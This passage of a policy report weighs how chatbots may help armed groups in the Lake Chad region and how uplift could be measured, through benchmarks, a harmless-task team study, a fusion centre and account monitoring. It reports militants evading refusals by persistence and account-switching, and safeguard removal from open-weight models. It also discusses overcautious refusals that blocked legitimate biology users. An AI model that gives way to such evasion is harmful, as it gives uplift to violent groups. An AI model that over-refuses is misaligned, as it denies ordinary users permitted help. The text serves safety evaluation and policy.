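Persistence also matters, because former members described refusals as manageable. The pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark ended each conversation after one answer, but Anthropic already tests longer conversations, so developers have partly dealt with this problem. Besides refusal rates, testers could report how long a trained team takes to get a usable answer. A safeguard that delays a team for a week may be worth having even if it eventually fails, particularly if the provider closes the account in the meantime.

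Tests in English could overstate or understate the uplift to armed groups around Lake Chad, where many people speak Hausa or Kanuri. In languages with little training data, safeguards may work less well, but the model's advice may also be worse. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. Testers need to measure refusals and accuracy together in each language, since a model that answers every request in Kanuri but gets the answers wrong provides little uplift. A unit with one good English speaker could avoid the language problem by using the model in English.

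Former members also said they moved between accounts when a provider blocked one or when one became risky to use. Each company tests its own model, so its results don't show what the group could get from all the services it uses. An independent tester could put the same requests to all the main services and report the share that none answered usefully. That share matters more than any single company's score when a group has several subscriptions.

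The frameworks' assumptions about skill also fit insurgents poorly. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of an undergraduate science degree. A commander with ten years of combat experience may have no degree but know far more about ambushes than any student volunteer. He may gain less from a chatbot because he already knows most of the information it gives, or more because he can spot its mistakes. Only a test with experienced people could show which effect is larger.

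Developers can already describe more organised attackers when they think the threat is serious enough. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in terms of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs. An equivalent description for conventional attacks might specify a five-person unit with some combat experience, one laptop, unreliable internet and a contact abroad.

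### A study with harmless tasks

Researchers could test such teams without asking anyone to plan violence. Suppose they recruit 720 mechanics, drivers and farm workers and divide them into 180 teams of four. Over four days, each team makes two repairs to unfamiliar farm machinery and two plans for delivering food to cut-off villages with a few trucks. Halfway through each delivery exercise, the researchers announce that a bridge has closed, so the team has to change its plan.

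Everyone works in the language they normally use. Only one member of each team may consult its source of help, as in Boko Haram's units, and the others pass questions to that person. The researchers randomly assign 36 teams to each arm.

| Arm | Source of help |
|---|---|
| No AI | Paper maps and manuals for similar machines |
| Web search | The same, plus a search engine with AI answers switched off |
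| Human trainer | The same, plus an expert who answers messages once a day |
| Hosted models | The same, plus accounts with several chatbots |
| Open-weight model | The same, plus a model on an offline laptop |

Teams that need the internet get two hours of it a day. Before they start, every team gets one day of instruction from the same teachers, half on general problem-solving and half on the team's own source of help. Without this precaution, the study could not separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the teaching. The accounts from ISWAP's camps have the same problem.

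Each job earns a score from 0 to 100. For repairs, the score depends on whether the machine runs under load for an hour, how long the repair took and how many parts the team ruined. Ruined parts count because bad advice can leave a team worse off than no advice. For deliveries, the score is the percentage of food that reaches the right village on time in a computer simulation.

After each team leaves, mechanics who do not know its study arm inspect the machines. Researchers copy the delivery plans into a standard form because a chatbot's phrasing could reveal the team's arm. The mechanics also guess each team's arm, and if the blinding works, they should be right about a fifth of the time.

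For an armed organisation, the most relevant comparison is between hosted models and the human trainer. The researchers should decide in advance how large a gain would matter, for example 10 points. If team averages have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study with 36 teams in each condition has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points. The 95 percent confidence interval would extend about seven points either side of the measured gain.

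A measured gain of 2 points would then have an interval from −5 to 9 and would count as no material uplift over a trainer, because the whole interval lies below 10. A gain of 5 points would be inconclusive, with an interval from −2 to 12, and a gain of 12 points would count as uplift. Requiring the interval to exclude a meaningful gain keeps evaluators from treating a small, noisy study's failure to find an effect as evidence of safety.

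A model that only matched the trainer could still help a group whose trainers had died. Comparing its results with the no-AI and web-search arms would show how much such a group could gain. Comparing the offline and hosted model arms would help providers, because closing a group's accounts would achieve little if the offline model did as well as the hosted ones.

Paying 720 people $50 a day for five days would cost $180,000, not counting machinery, staff and travel. As with the laboratory trial, the results could be out of date by the time they appeared.

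Stand-in tasks leave out much of what armed groups face. A chatbot will answer questions about tractors, so the study would measure how useful its advice is when it doesn't refuse. Researchers would still need response benchmarks to measure how often it refuses real requests. Some military equipment, unlike tractors, has no public manual, so researchers should include a few obscure machines. The teams also wouldn't be under fire or facing an enemy that studies their methods and adapts. The study could provide evidence at the task-performance step of the evidence ladder, but it could not show that raids would succeed more often or that a group would attempt more of them.

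### Combining company, intelligence and field evidence

Field researchers, providers and intelligence agencies each hold part of the evidence on what happens outside an experiment. A former fighter may remember a training session, a provider may have the conversations, and an intelligence agency may know who attended. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where American officials and AI companies could combine this evidence. It would handle classified and company data, assess threats, run classified tests of models and give companies a regular channel for reporting suspicious behaviour.

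The centre would need secure buildings and computers, and staff with security clearances. Hersman expects clearances to be slow and limited to American citizens, so she suggests a small core of cleared experts and less secret versions of reports for everyone else. Companies that share findings about weapons can also break export-control laws, and rivals that pool information can raise problems under competition law. She proposes legal protection for companies that take part in good faith.

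To protect privacy, Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of the centre and bar the use of its data for law enforcement or punitive regulation. These limits would make companies more willing to take part but make uplift harder to study. Checking when ISWAP asked about motorcycles, for example, requires linking a particular account to an event. The provider could do the matching itself, but outsiders would have to trust its work.

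The centre would also start with biology, because Hersman sees relative consensus that biological risks are coming. She told the Washington Examiner that terrorists mainly use AI for "operational assistance", so the centre's first work would not address the use she considers most common. A researcher such as Juelich, who is based in Britain and works with witnesses in Nigeria, would probably contribute evidence without seeing the centre's analysis of it.

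Heath's alternative is a less secret channel, perhaps run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. GIFCT already helps platforms recognise copies of known terrorist content, and Heath would have it cover patterns of chatbot misuse too. Foreign companies and researchers could join such a channel more easily, but intelligence agencies would share less with it. The channel seems the better place to start for conventional uses, where much of the evidence comes from interviews and company records rather than from intelligence agencies.

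### Watching accounts and refusing requests

OpenAI is already more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk, and it has improved its safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations. In Breaking Defense, Brobst goes further, proposing that companies work with police and intelligence agencies to find accounts that terrorists use, even if nothing in the conversations breaks the rules. This could catch users whose questions look harmless one at a time.

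False alarms are the main practical objection. Suppose a service has 500 million users, including 500 militants, and its software flags 90 percent of the militants and 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 450 militants and about 500,000 other people, so only about one flagged account in 1,100 would belong to a militant. If a tip from a defector or an intelligence agency narrowed the search to 50,000 accounts that included all 500 militants, the same software would flag the 450 militants and only about 50 other people.

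This is a strong argument for sharing information, but most people in the smaller pool would be ordinary residents of places like north-eastern Nigeria, whose conversations would receive more scrutiny because of where they live. Companies could reduce this harm by requiring a specific tip, setting an end date for the extra scrutiny, and having a person review each case before closing an account or calling the police.

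Refusing more requests also burdens ordinary users. Brobst's most important recommendation is to strengthen safeguards on translating weapons manuals and designing replacement parts. He imagines militants in the Sahel who capture a Russian machine gun and use AI to translate its manual into Bambara. Former Boko Haram members described similar uses, but soldiers, deminers and journalists also need such translations. Ordinary translation software might handle much of this translation, in which case a chatbot's refusal would prevent little.

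Anthropic's experience with biology shows that safeguards can affect many legitimate users. Claude Fable 5 switched to a less capable model when a biology question triggered its safeguards, and these included questions about laboratory results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these switches by about 85 percent in testing, so many of the earlier ones were evidently unnecessary. Anthropic also gives vetted organisations access to a version with fewer biology restrictions, but a mechanic who needs help with an old army truck is unlikely to apply for vetting.

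### Open weights and the weakest provider

Account monitoring doesn't cover an open-weight model running on a private laptop, so any test of the model has to come before its release. Hadley wants developers to try to remove their own safeguards before they release a model's weights, and then to publish the results. He knows of no major developer that has done so, although he thinks a competent team could do it in a few weeks. If the safeguards are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, he suggests a controlled release or none.

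Developers can object that they already know safeguards can be removed, because people have removed them from many earlier models. It would be more useful to measure what the altered model can still do. Researchers could include it in a study like the one with farm machinery and compare it with the best altered model already available. If it added almost nothing, withholding the new model would do little to limit attackers, but would deny hospitals, small companies and governments a model they could run privately.

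Each developer can point to the others to justify releasing a model. Google considers whether comparable models with weaker protections are already public, since its own release then adds less risk. Anthropic no longer commits to keeping risk acceptably low whatever its competitors do, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Juelich makes a similar point about armed groups, telling the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

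A group refused by one provider can switch to another, but the more permissive model may give less useful answers. Suppose the best chatbot could usefully answer 70 percent of a group's questions but refuses all of them, while a permissive rival usefully answers 50 percent. The first company's safeguards would still deprive the group of more than a quarter of the useful answers it could have had. That benefit disappears once a permissive model is as capable as the best one, so evaluators should track the capability gap between the best model and the best one that will answer.
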